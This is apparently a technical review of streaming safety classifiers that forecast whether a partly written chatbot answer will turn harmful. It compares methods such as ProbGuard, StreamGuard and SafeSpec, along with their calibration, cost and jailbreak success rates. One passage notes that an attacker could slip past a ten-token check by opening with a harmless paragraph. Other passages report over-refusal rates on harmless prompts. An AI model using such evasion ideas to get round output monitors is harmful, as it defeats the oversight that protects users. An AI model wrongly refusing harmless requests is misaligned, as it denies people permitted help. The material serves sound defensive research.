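Kavumba and colleagues labelled tokens near the start of each answer densely and later tokens more sparsely, then tested how much sparser the labels could be. Labelling the first 64 tokens and every fourth token after that gave an output F1 of 82.0, while labelling only the first token and every eighth token after it gave 81.9. In an answer of 400 tokens, the first schedule requires continuations from 148 positions and the second from about 51.

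Output F1 stayed between 81.1 and 82.0 across all the schedules. The lowest score came from labelling the first token and every fourth token after it, even though this produces more labels than the every-eighth schedule. These results appear to come from single training runs, so the small differences may be chance. Neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text and usually have similar risks, so labelling both adds little. Labelling fewer tokens in more answers is probably a better use of the same number of continuations.

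### Copying the final label to every prefix

A forecaster can be trained with much less compute if every prefix is labeled by how its one actual answer ended. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used this method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their output classifier predicts at each token whether the full answer will be harmful, and its loss function compares each prediction with the same final label.

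When a full response's label is copied to one of its prefixes, the copied label is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's risk with N = 1, because the actual ending is one continuation of that prefix. Kavumba and colleagues object that copying labels marks harmless openings such as "The" as unsafe. This is true of individual labels, but their average over many responses that share a prefix is the risk, and training with cross-entropy recovers that average.

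Suppose 1,000 training answers to similar requests begin with "The" and 310 of them turn out unsafe. A classifier trained on copied labels gives "The" a score of about 0.31. If every answer had the same risk at that point, the standard error of the average label would be 0.015. Sampling 16 continuations of each prefix would reduce the standard error to 0.004 but would not change the expected score. The objection therefore shows that copied labels are noisy, but it doesn't show that they are biased.

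These figures underestimate the noise, because all the prefixes of one answer share the same label. A 400-token answer gives 400 labels but only one random outcome, whereas sampled targets use fresh continuations at each labelled token. A large model may also memorise which prompts had unsafe answers, especially if it is trained on each answer several times. More answers would reduce both problems. If generating a new answer takes no more compute than generating a continuation, 16,000 answers with copied labels could teach the model as much about early prefixes as 1,000 answers with 16 continuations each.

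The objection is stronger when the classifier's training answers do not come from the chatbot it will monitor. Copied labels are unbiased only for the mix of answers in the training data. Sharma and colleagues used a model without safety training to generate both harmful and harmless answers to each synthetic prompt. If half the answers that begin with "The" are harmful in such a dataset, the classifier learns to give that opening a score of 0.5, even if the monitored chatbot would refuse 99% of the time. Sampling continuations from the monitored chatbot would correct this. StreamGuard's four models correct it only to the extent that they behave like that chatbot.

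### Should a harmless opening score 0.5?

Sharma and colleagues also changed their classifier's target during training, gradually replacing the score at each token with the highest score so far. They did this because a service cannot reverse a decision to stop an answer. They found that the change improved performance, but the resulting score is no longer a plain forecast.

For example, suppose the bomb prefix's risk of 0.31 changes to 0.05 after "understand" or 0.70 after "gather", as before, and then stays the same for 20 tokens. If the classifier gives the prefix a score of 0.31, its highest score so far cannot fall to 0.05 after "understand", and the loss penalizes the classifier at each of those 20 tokens. A score of about 0.07 for the prefix gives the lowest total loss. This rule therefore trains the classifier to keep its score low until the risk is unlikely to fall again.

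In a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider two answers with the same harmless opening, one of which turns harmful. They note that if each answer's label is copied to its opening, training with ordinary cross-entropy pushes the opening's score to 0.5. That is the correct forecast if the two endings are equally likely, but they consider it a mistake because the opening itself is harmless.

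Their solution weights tokens differently in the loss. The classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activations. It gives each token a raw score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the token's weight is proportional to the exponential of that score. If 99 tokens score −3 and one scores 3, that one token receives 80% of the weight. Low scores during the harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore add little to the loss, while a single confident false alarm in a harmless answer dominates it.

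The team compared the loss functions using the same probe and training data, and set every threshold to give a 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary conversations. The loss function with both weighting and averaging let the fewest jailbreak attacks through, and the one with neither let through the most. This setup controls for the differences that complicate the StreamGuard comparison, and the result favours a score that stays low until harm is likely.

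It doesn't settle the case against sampled forecasts. The probe learned from one label for each complete conversation, and the test counted an attack as blocked if the probe raised an alarm at any point, even after harmful text had appeared. A refusal rate of 0.1% also allows few early warnings. A service that can wrongly stop only one conversation in 1,000 can't routinely stop answers whose risk is 0.5, because even if that estimate is accurate, about half of them would have stayed safe. The score is more useful to a service that uses it to trigger a second check.

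### Streaming classifiers that do not sample

FreoStream, which predicts a summary of the rest of an answer before confirming an alarm, learns from one actual ending per example. Wang and colleagues cut answers at random points and had GPT-4o write a summary of what might follow and a safety assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the summaries with the real endings, and the researchers removed those that didn't match. In another test, with DeepSeek-R1 as the chatbot, checking alarms with a second model reduced the share of wrongly blocked answers from 20.9% to 9.4%, while the jailbreak success rate stayed at about 6.4%. The second model runs only after an alarm, so it can cancel a false one but can't catch harm that the first model missed.

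Li and colleagues trained their streaming content monitor (SCM) on labels for individual words. A language model marks the harmful sentences in an answer, and a simple rule labels the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. They also trained SCM to predict the label of the whole answer, and penalized it for predicting that an answer was harmful without flagging any of its tokens. In use, SCM stops an answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens as harmful, between one and ten.

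The largest version of SCM had an F1 of 97.5, averaged over the safe and harmful classes, on the paper's own dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers. A model of the same size trained only on complete answers scored 78.6 on partial ones, because it wrongly flagged 37% of the safe answers. On average, SCM stopped a harmful answer after reading 18% of it.

Some of this speed may come from how Li and colleagues built the dataset. Before filtering, 5,726 of its 14,064 harmful answers came from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training. That model wrote none of the safe answers, so SCM could have learned to recognise its style within a few sentences. Continuing each prefix with the same model would remove this clue, because that model would write both the safe and unsafe endings.

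## ProbGuard: calibration of single-pass scores against sampled risk

Huang and colleagues tested whether the scores from their classifier, ProbGuard, match the share of continuations that end unsafe, for example whether 31% do when the score is 0.31. They had three chatbots begin answers to risky prompts, sampled 16 continuations of each prefix, and compared the unsafe share with the score ProbGuard gave in a single pass over the prefix. The tests of StreamGuard don't include this comparison and show only how many answers it stopped and missed.

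ProbGuard's training targets came from the same procedure, with continuations of up to 512 tokens at temperature 1 and CalibEval as the judge. According to the model page *CalibEval*, the judge is a version of RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019. RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens at once, so it may have missed the end of the longest answers.

The 3,000 training prompts, all harmful, came from the safety datasets PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU), WildGuard and S-Eval. The test used 1,000 other prompts from each dataset. The main version of ProbGuard starts from Qwen3-8B and is trained with cross-entropy loss to predict the unsafe share from prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens.

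### An input made of probabilities

StreamGuard takes the words of the answer as input, while ProbGuard receives the chatbot's 50 most probable next tokens at each step and combines them as follows.

1. Rescale the 50 probabilities so that they add up to 1.
2. Turn each candidate token back into text and split that text into ProbGuard's own tokens. Chatbots divide words differently, so their token numbers don't match.
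3. Look up the embedding of each piece, the list of numbers that represents a token inside a language model, and average the pieces of each candidate.
4. Average the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

After "To build a bomb, first you must", the weighted average would be 60% of the embedding for "understand" plus 40% of the embedding for "gather". A prefix of ten tokens becomes ten such averages, which ProbGuard takes as input along with the user's prompt. It doesn't need access to the chatbot's internal activations, so one classifier can work with several chatbots.

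The rejected candidates don't affect what the chatbot writes next, so they can only help ProbGuard estimate how this particular chatbot tends to behave. The averages also leave out which token the chatbot drew. ProbGuard therefore gets the same input whether the prefix ends in "understand" (a risk of 0.05) or "gather" (0.70). Its best prediction is 0.31 for both, with an average squared error of 0.10. The next step's probabilities would normally show which token was drawn.

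Chatbots that sample their answers would still have this problem, but it disappears if the chatbot always picks the most probable token, as in the example code that Huang and colleagues published with the model.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the target, so lower scores are better. The target here is the fraction of the 16 sampled continuations that are unsafe.

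To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), Huang and colleagues sort the predictions into ten bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). They find the gap between the average prediction and the average target in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more prefixes. The table applies both measures to three imaginary classifiers and four prefixes.

| | Target | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
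|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Prefix 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Prefix 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Prefix 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Brier score | | 0.156 | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.08 | 0.125 |

Classifier A can't tell a safe prefix from a dangerous one, but it has a perfect ECE because its four predictions fall in one bin and their average is right. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives the same counterexample. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which trains language models with a calibrated judge, reports ECE but never uses it to choose between methods.

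In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, two versions of ProbGuard also had similar ECEs but very different Brier scores. A variant that read the chatbot's internal activations had an ECE of 0.029, close to the standard version's 0.025, but its Brier score of 0.089 was six times the standard version's.

ECE values from other papers on guard models usually don't measure calibration against sampled risk. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares a guard model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is correct. Each text has a fixed label, so this comparison doesn't require sampling continuations.

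### Results after ten tokens

Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 baselines. Two prompt the chatbot to say how confident it is, six are ordinary guard models, two are streaming classifiers, and three are probes that use the chatbot's activations. The table gives Brier scores for prefixes of ten tokens. Llama Guard 3 is Meta's guard model, and ShieldHead is one of the probes.

| Chatbot | Prompts | ProbGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Llama Guard 3 | Best baseline |
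|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | PKU | 0.014 | 0.115 | 0.401 | 0.115 (Qwen3Guard-Stream) |
| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 0.022 | 0.117 | 0.254 | 0.117 (Qwen3Guard-Stream) |
| Qwen3-8B | S-Eval | 0.056 | 0.254 | 0.365 | 0.211 (GPT-Safeguard) |
| Llama 3 8B | PKU | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.377 | 0.088 (ShieldHead) |
| Llama 3 8B | WildGuard | 0.033 | 0.162 | 0.254 | 0.084 (ShieldHead) |
| Llama 3 8B | S-Eval | 0.069 | 0.316 | 0.292 | 0.134 (ShieldHead) |
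| Gemma 2 9B | PKU | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.367 | 0.010 (Qwen3Guard-Stream) |
| Gemma 2 9B | WildGuard | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.223 | 0.039 (Qwen3Guard-Stream) |
| Gemma 2 9B | S-Eval | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.265 | 0.070 (Qwen3Guard-Stream) |

ProbGuard has the lowest Brier score in every row. Its average is 0.029, about 80% below Qwen3Guard-Stream's 0.142. ShieldHead has a slightly lower ECE than ProbGuard for Llama 3 on S-Eval (0.094 against 0.099), although the paper claims that ProbGuard has the best ECE in all nine settings.

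That setting is also the hardest for ProbGuard. The easiest is Gemma 2 on PKU, probably because Gemma 2 refuses nearly all of the PKU requests, so a low score is nearly always right.

Longer prefixes helped a little. Between 5 and 20 tokens, the 8B version's Brier score fell from 0.0174 to 0.0157 and its ECE from 0.023 to 0.014. The Brier score of the smallest version, 0.6B, fell only from 0.0241 to 0.0232. If these figures come from Qwen3-8B on PKU, like the Brier score of 0.0141 at ten tokens, the 8B version did best near the middle of its training range and slightly worse at 20 tokens, which is outside that range.

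### Noise in the test targets

Even a classifier that knew every true risk would not get a Brier score of zero, because each target comes from only 16 continuations. For a prediction $f$, a true risk $r$ and a target $\hat r$ from $N$ continuations, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\hat r)^2\big] = (f-r)^2 + \frac{r(1-r)}{N}$$

The second term is the sampling variance of the target. In the sampling experiment on Qwen3-8B and PKU, $r(1-r)$ averaged about 0.09, so sampling noise accounts for about 0.09/16, or 0.006, of ProbGuard's 0.014. The remaining 0.0085 corresponds to a typical error of 0.09 in the predicted risk.

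Sampling $n$ continuations in that setting gives an average squared error of 0.09/$n$, which equals 0.0085 when $n$ is between 10 and 11. One ProbGuard score is therefore about as accurate as sampling ten continuations, at least by CalibEval's standard.

The same calculation gives a much worse result for Llama 3 on S-Eval. Noise can account for at most 0.016 of the 0.069, and it reaches that maximum only if every prefix has a risk of 0.5. The typical error is therefore at least 0.23, and sampling five continuations would estimate the risk at least as accurately.

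Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, derive the formula for a related problem, predicting how often a model will answer a question correctly. Huang and colleagues cite this paper for their metrics. The paper reduces the noise by sampling 100 answers per question and shows how to remove the rest by subtracting $\hat r(1-\hat r)/(N-1)$ from each squared error. This correction is the same for every classifier, so it changes the ratios between their errors but not their ranking. On Qwen3-8B and PKU, Qwen3Guard-Stream's error is 8 times ProbGuard's before the correction and 13 times afterwards.

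### What a constant would score

A Brier score of 0.401 is hard to interpret without the score of a baseline that ignores the text. Huang and colleagues report no such baseline, but the average of $r(1-r)$ is enough to calculate the scores of several for Qwen3-8B and PKU. The last two rows assume an average target of 0.2, since the paper does not give the actual value.

| Rule | Brier score | Baselines that did worse |
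|---|---|---|
| A random number between 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 8 of 13 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.17 | 10 of 13 |
| Always 0 | 0.12 | 12 of 13 |
| Always 0.2 | 0.08 | 13 of 13 |

Yang and colleagues include the random rule in their own tests and write that any useful method should beat it, but most of ProbGuard's baselines do not.

The result in the last row also holds under other assumptions. Always predicting the average would beat every baseline if the average was below about 0.27. The average was probably no higher than 0.31, because above that, the worst baseline, which scored 0.603, would have done worse than always predicting 1.

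These weak scores mostly show that the baselines measure something other than the probability that a response will become unsafe. If all the ten-token openings were harmless, a perfect boundary detector would correctly give each of them a score of 0, and its Brier score would be the 0.12 in the third row, about the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream's. Llama Guard 3 probably overestimates the risk instead. Its Brier score with Gemma on PKU was 0.367, which suggests that it reacted to the harmful request and gave high scores to answers that were turning into refusals.

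ProbGuard does more than predict the average target. If that average was between 0.2 and 0.3, the best constant prediction would have an error between 0.08 and 0.13, and ProbGuard's error of 0.014 is more than four fifths lower.

ProbGuard also had the advantage of being trained on labels from CalibEval, the judge that labelled the test set. If CalibEval only made occasional mistakes, at the rates measured on PKU, this advantage would be small, because the mistakes would add at most 0.003 to the Brier score of a classifier that predicted the true risk perfectly. A difference between judges in what counts as unsafe could matter far more. If GPT-5 flagged 41% of harmless continuations and CalibEval 6%, as they did with PKU's safe answers, a classifier that predicted GPT-5's verdicts perfectly would have a Brier score of 0.13 on harmless prefixes.

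### Recalibrating the baselines

Developers can often correct a guard model's scores without retraining it. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the score's logit by a constant fitted on labelled examples. A constant of 5 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.71.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that most gave overconfident scores. Temperature scaling improved their calibration, especially for judging answers. In Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026), one fitted constant per model reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The ECE of the guard model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) fell from 4.3% to 1.5%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guard models to be robust to rewording improved their calibration about as much as temperature scaling did.

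Temperature scaling would not be enough for ProbGuard's baselines, because it can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a guard model gives 0.9 to prefixes with a risk of 0.1, temperature scaling can lower the score no further than 0.5. Isotonic regression could map 0.9 to 0.1, because it fits a rising step function from scores to observed risks.

Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression to two of their baselines, and one result shows that comparisons without this correction can be misleading. They asked Qwen3-8B whether it could answer each question in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and used the probability of "Yes" as the prediction. The model answered only 3% of the questions correctly. Isotonic regression reduced the Brier score from 0.60 to 0.028, but the corrected predictions ranked the questions no better than chance, so nearly all of the improvement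 came from lowering the predictions to match the model's low accuracy.

The published comparison did not apply this correction to ProbGuard's baselines. Some of them may rank prefixes quite well but give scores that are too high or too low overall. Huang and colleagues do not report the rank correlation between the baselines' scores and the sampled risk, which would show whether a baseline has a poor ranking that recalibration cannot improve.

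### Probabilities or plain tokens

Huang and colleagues tested the unusual input by training another version on the same targets but giving it the plain tokens of the prefix. The table shows results on PKU.

| Chatbot | Brier, probabilities | Brier, tokens | ECE, probabilities | ECE, tokens | Best baseline's Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0141 | 0.0159 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0227 | 0.0286 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.088 |
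| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0043 | 0.0055 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

For Qwen3-8B, the version with plain tokens achieves 98% of the improvement over the best baseline, compared with 91% for Llama and 79% for Gemma. Adding the probabilities lowers the Brier score for all three chatbots but worsens ECE for two of them. The probabilities seem to help modestly, and most for Llama. Most of ProbGuard's advantage comes from training on the quantity that the test measures.

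The poor result for internal activations, with a Brier score of 0.089, is harder to explain. A chatbot computes its token probabilities from its final activations, so the activations contain at least as much information. The difference must lie in how well the classifier learned to use them. For two of the three models Yang and colleagues tested, a linear formula that used activations and was trained on sampled outcomes was the best method on most datasets.

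Every version in the ablation used 16 continuations per prefix, so it doesn't show that this many are necessary. Yang and colleagues found that their linear probes performed about as well when trained on targets from 10 samples as on targets from 100. On factual questions with Qwen3-8B, the Brier score was 0.108 with 10 samples and 0.116 with 100. Training a version of ProbGuard on one continuation per prefix would show how much the other 15 contribute.

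### Stopping jailbreaks after ten tokens

Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop answers. They took 100 harmful prompts each from AdvBench and HarmBench and applied six jailbreak methods to Qwen3-8B. Each classifier checked the answer after ten tokens, and GPT-5 judged whether the attack had succeeded. The table shows success rates averaged over the six methods.

| Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench | Overall |
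|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| ProbGuard, 8B | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.75% |
| ProbGuard, 0.6B | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| XGuard | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| SCM | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 16.7% | 2.2% | 9.4% |

Out of 1,200 attack attempts, 9 succeeded against ProbGuard and 29 against Llama Guard 3. The difference would be about three standard errors if the attempts were independent, but all six methods reuse the same prompts. On HarmBench, ProbGuard and XGuard each let 4 attacks through.

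Llama Guard 3 came second here despite its Brier score of 0.401 on PKU. Every prompt in this test is harmful, so a classifier can do well by recognising the request and ignoring the answer. A classifier that stopped every answer would achieve the best possible attack success rate, 0%. The paper does not report how often any of the defences wrongly stops harmless answers, so the table cannot show which defence is best.

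The calibration results suggest that ProbGuard does not give high scores to most answers that are turning into refusals of harmful requests. If it did, it could not have reached 0.014 on PKU. The results provide no such evidence for ordinary requests, because the training prompts were all harmful and the test prompts came from the same three safety datasets.

Huang and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to maximise F1 on held-out PKU prompts. This applies the same rule to every classifier but does not give them equal false-alarm rates. For example, a classifier with uninformative scores gets its highest F1 by flagging everything.

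Using GPT-5 as the judge may also favour the classifiers that stop the most answers, because GPT-5 can mistake a harmless answer for a successful attack only if the classifier lets it through.

The six attacks were designed to manipulate chatbots, and the paper describes none that also tries to fool ProbGuard. An attacker who knew about the check at ten tokens could ask for an answer that opens with a harmless paragraph. On the model's download page, Huang and colleagues recommend combining ProbGuard with moderation of the full response in high-risk applications. They also advise providers to test it on traffic like their own, since the evaluation was mainly in English.

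### Making the comparison fair

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses a procedure that would suit ProbGuard's baselines. It splits the labelled data in half at random 20 times, fits every method's calibration on the same number of examples from one half, and tests on the other. Applying this procedure to prefixes would calibrate the scores of Llama Guard 3 and the other baselines to future risk. The table should also include the best constant prediction.

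StreamGuard belongs in the comparison as well. It is the closest existing system, and Kavumba and colleagues published it four months before ProbGuard, but it is not among the 13 baselines. Its targets come from four other models and a different judge, so it would also need recalibration.

The test should use new continuations, perhaps 100 per prefix, and people should label a sample of them, so that no classifier benefits from having learned patterns specific to CalibEval. Some prompts should come from datasets not used to train ProbGuard, because forecasts can fail badly outside their training data. Yang and colleagues found that a probe trained on Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems had a Brier score of 0.047 on other mathematics problems but 0.857 on SimpleQA, where random numbers would score 0.311.

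Research on guard models since ProbGuard appeared in August 2026 has improved calibration in other ways, but the calibration is against labels for existing texts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the words of a text. Its average ECE was 0.088, against 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. They also revealed prompts to several guard models one token at a time. The phrase "credit card details" alone could push the standard models to near certainty, and moving it within the sentence could reverse their classification. A classifier that reads prefixes must handle the same kind of partial evidence. *UniGuard* (2026) penalizes a model during training when its confidence in one version of a text doesn't match how reliably it labels the same case in other formats, and it penalizes overconfidence more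 heavily.

Good calibration alone does not prevent missed detections or limit false alarms. In Hu's tests, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but missed 54% of the harmful items. *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that temperature scaling does not guarantee a false positive rate at a given threshold, and sets the threshold from known harmless cases instead. For early stopping, a provider could score 999 harmless answers at ten tokens and stop a new answer only if it scores above the tenth-highest of them. If new harmless answers resemble those 999, this rule would stop at most 1% of them on average. Comparing ProbGuard and Llama Guard 3 at thresholds set this way would show which blocks more attacks for the same number of wrongly stopped answers.

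## Cost, speed and use on real traffic

Suppose a service checks a 500-token answer every 10 tokens, and the chatbot generates 16 continuations of 512 tokens at each check. The continuations total 50 × 16 × 512, or about 410,000 tokens, roughly 820 times the length of the answer. The judge also has to read 800 finished answers.

The delay is as serious as the expense. Kavumba and colleagues measured Llama 3 8B at 9.8 milliseconds per token on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. At that speed, the answer takes 4.9 seconds to write and one continuation takes 5.0 seconds. Extra GPUs let the 16 continuations run in parallel, but the model still has to write each one token by token. If the chatbot keeps writing during the first check, it finishes the answer before the result arrives. If it pauses for every check, the user waits more than four minutes longer.

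### Cheaper ways to sample

The table shows changes to one part of the plan at a time, then three of the changes combined. The early-stopping rows assume a risk of 0.05 and a service that stops sampling after eight unsafe or nine safe endings.

| Plan | Tokens generated | Multiple of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 checks, 16 continuations of 512 tokens | 410,000 | 820 |
| Continuations end at token 500, like the answer | 196,000 | 390 |
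| Early stopping | 243,000 | 490 |
| Continuations of 64 tokens | 51,000 | 100 |
| A check every 100 tokens | 41,000 | 82 |
| Early stopping, 64 tokens, a check every 100 | 3,000 | 6 |

Checking less often can miss a sudden jump in risk, and shorter continuations miss harm that would appear later. Early stopping saves less when the continuations run in parallel.

Sharing the computation of the prefix has no such drawback. While a model generates text, the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache. All 16 continuations can start from the cache that the chatbot built while writing the answer. Without it, the model would have to reprocess 204,000 tokens of prefix over the 50 checks, and the prompt 800 times. The cache doesn't reduce the number of tokens generated, though, and generation is the slower part, because a model can process many known tokens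 at once but has to generate new ones one after another.

### How fast single-pass classifiers are

Kavumba and colleagues timed seven versions of StreamGuard on H100s, starting 1,024 tokens into a text and averaging over the next 1,024. A decision took from 2.4 milliseconds with the smallest version to 9.5 milliseconds with the 8B version. On average, the 8B version only just keeps up with Llama 3 8B, but it is much faster than Llama 3 70B, which took 99.2 milliseconds per token on two GPUs. StreamGuard stops an answer only after flagging two tokens in a row, so the user sees both unless the service briefly delays the text.

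Huang and colleagues report that ProbGuard-8B took 36.4 seconds to score 1,000 prefixes of ten tokens, or 36 milliseconds each. The 0.6B version took 12.8 seconds, or 13 milliseconds per prefix. These times are not directly comparable with StreamGuard's because the GPUs were different and ProbGuard processed each prompt and prefix from the start, while StreamGuard processed only one new token.

Sampling 16 continuations from Llama 3 8B takes nearly 140 times as long as computing one ProbGuard-8B score, even if the continuations all run in parallel. In ProbGuard's best-documented setting, one score was about as accurate as an estimate from ten continuations. Live sampling would add little for a chatbot and prompts like the ones in that setting.

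### Sampling before and after deployment

Sampling continuations to train a classifier takes far less compute than sampling them live. Huang and colleagues generated at most 811 million tokens of continuations, even if they labelled all 11 prefix lengths for all three chatbots' answers to the 3,000 training prompts. Live sampling under the original plan would use that many tokens on about 2,000 answers.

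Labelling time depends heavily on the judge. In Huang and colleagues' tests, CalibEval labelled 1,000 answers in 4.9 seconds, while GPT-5 took 2,148 seconds. At those speeds, labelling all 1.6 million continuations would take CalibEval about two hours and GPT-5 more than five weeks.

After deployment, a provider can use sampling to audit the classifier. It can check the low scores just by judging the finished answers. The answers that the service stopped have no endings, so the provider can sample one continuation of each to estimate how many would have stayed safe. If 400 of 1,000 stopped answers end safely, about 40% of the stops were unnecessary, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. This takes at most 512,000 tokens, and no user has to wait for it.

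### Sampling only when the classifier is unsure

A classifier that needs little compute can also select which answers to check with a method that needs more. Huang and colleagues cite a system by McKenzie and colleagues in which simple probes on a model's activations act as a first filter for more compute-intensive monitors. OpenAI's LASER method similarly combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful examples for safety evaluations.

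Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 answers after ten tokens. The service lets 96,000 answers with scores near 0 continue and stops 1,000 with scores near 1. The other 3,000 all score 0.42. That score is calibrated on average, but 2,100 of these answers have a risk of 0.3 and 900 have a risk of 0.7.

The service samples 16 continuations of each of the 3,000 answers and stops an answer if at least eight of its continuations end unsafe. This takes up to 25 million tokens, about half as many as the 100,000 answers themselves. Sampling continuations for all 100,000 would take 819 million tokens. The table compares this rule with the alternatives, assuming a judge that makes no mistakes.

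| Treatment of the 3,000 uncertain answers | Safe answers stopped | Unsafe answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Let all of them continue | 0 | 1,260 |
| Stop all of them | 1,740 | 0 |
| Sample 16 continuations of each | 372 | 599 |
| Stop those with a true risk above 0.5 | 270 | 630 |
| Hold the text back, finish the answer and judge it | 0 | 0 |

Sampling avoids almost four fifths of the unnecessary stops, but nearly half of the unsafe answers still reach the user. Sampling more continuations would hardly reduce these errors. Even with an exact estimate, about as many would remain, because a partial answer with a risk of 0.3 still ends unsafe three times in ten.

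The last row shows why live sampling is hard to justify here. The chatbot can finish a 500-token answer in the time it takes to write a 512-token continuation. A service that holds each answer back for five seconds can judge the real ending instead of estimating what it might be. This requires 3,000 verdicts instead of 48,000 and no extra generation.

Sampling is easier to justify when answers are long. At Llama 3 8B's speed, a 3,000-token answer takes 29 seconds to finish, while 512-token continuations still take five seconds. However, these continuations miss any harm that starts after they end. A service may also want alternative continuations so it can replace an unsafe passage instead of stopping the answer.

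In either case, the 96,000 low-scoring answers get no extra sampling. If one in 1,000 of them becomes unsafe, users will see 96 unsafe answers.

### Resampling an unsafe passage

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds resampling to speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft text for it to check. In the main test, Qwen3-1.7B drafts an answer one step at a time and Qwen3-32B checks each step. A small classifier attached to the larger model scores the step for safety. If the score is below 0.4, SafeSpec deletes the step and inserts an instruction to refuse if the text is harmful. The small model then drafts 20 new versions of the step, and SafeSpec keeps the one with the highest safety score.

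These candidates are single steps, so SafeSpec doesn't estimate how the answer will end. It relies on the chance that at least one candidate will be safe. If each has a 10% chance of being safe, 20 candidates include a safe one 88% of the time. But "safe" here means only that the classifier gives a score of at least 0.4. Choosing the highest of 20 scores also favours candidates that the classifier scores too highly. SafeSpec stops after a set number of retries and offers no formal guarantee.

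Across seven jailbreak methods, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 7%. The rate was 27% with one new candidate instead of 20, and 44% with 20 candidates but no inserted sentence, so the sentence reduced it more than the extra candidates did.

On mathematics and science questions, SafeSpec resampled 0.04 times per prompt and ran 2.06 times as fast as the large model alone. The same drafting method without safety checks ran 2.14 times as fast. Under attack, SafeSpec resampled 3.81 times per prompt and ran 0.87 times as fast as the large model alone.

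Xu and colleagues also tried refusing at the first low score. This cut attack success to 1% but raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, from SafeSpec's 10% to 73%. They conclude that resampling saves harmless answers that wrongly receive a low score. But they report an average of only 0.32 resamplings per XSTest prompt, so at most 32% of the prompts can have led to a low score. The two versions should behave identically until the first low score, so the 73% is hard to explain, and resampling may help less than it appears to.

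SafeSpec was also compared with the simpler approach of finishing the answer and then judging it, using a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. The simpler approach had an attack success rate of 2%, lower than SafeSpec's, but its refusal rate on XSTest was 22%. A larger guard model might raise fewer false alarms, but would need more memory.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) resamples one claim at a time. A claim is a stretch of text that ends where a full stop or line break is likely. After each claim, a guard model scores the risk of the text so far. If the risk is too high, the system deletes the claim and samples another from the same point. If repeated attempts fail, it randomly changes the chatbot's cache to produce more varied text.

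Its main guarantee is an upper limit on risk. Kang and colleagues run the system on test prompts, average the guard model's risk scores and calculate a limit that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If 100 test answers all have a risk score of zero, the 95% limit is about 0.03, as under the rule of three. The inequalities behind this limit bound only the average risk over similar prompts, although Kang and colleagues word the result as if it covered each answer. The guarantee also depends on the guard model's scores, so harm that the model fails to detect counts as safe.

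According to a further theorem in the paper, without the random changes, the system's answers have the same distribution as the chatbot's own answers once the flagged ones are removed. The algorithm doesn't achieve this in general, because it returns only to the start of the flagged claim. Suppose "understand" and "gather" both begin harmless first claims, and the guard model flags the second claim 5% of the time after "understand" and 70% after "gather". Removing the flagged answers would leave "gather" in 17% of the rest, but resampling only the second claim keeps it at 40%. Correcting this would require knowing how likely a later claim is to be flagged after each first claim.

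C-SafeGen took about seven seconds per answer, or less than five when the guard model reused its own cache. Generating ten full answers and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds. The comparison doesn't include a time for a single unprotected answer, but if the ten answers were generated one after another, each took about four seconds.

### Continuing real conversations

No provider has publicly described sampling continuations of every live answer. OpenAI does resample real conversations, but before a model's release, to predict how often the model will misbehave.

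*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. The researchers cut each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next response, which GPT-5 grades for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the new model writes the whole response, the result does not estimate the risk that a partly written one becomes unsafe. Each conversation gets one new response, which is the best way to divide a fixed number of responses when estimating an average.

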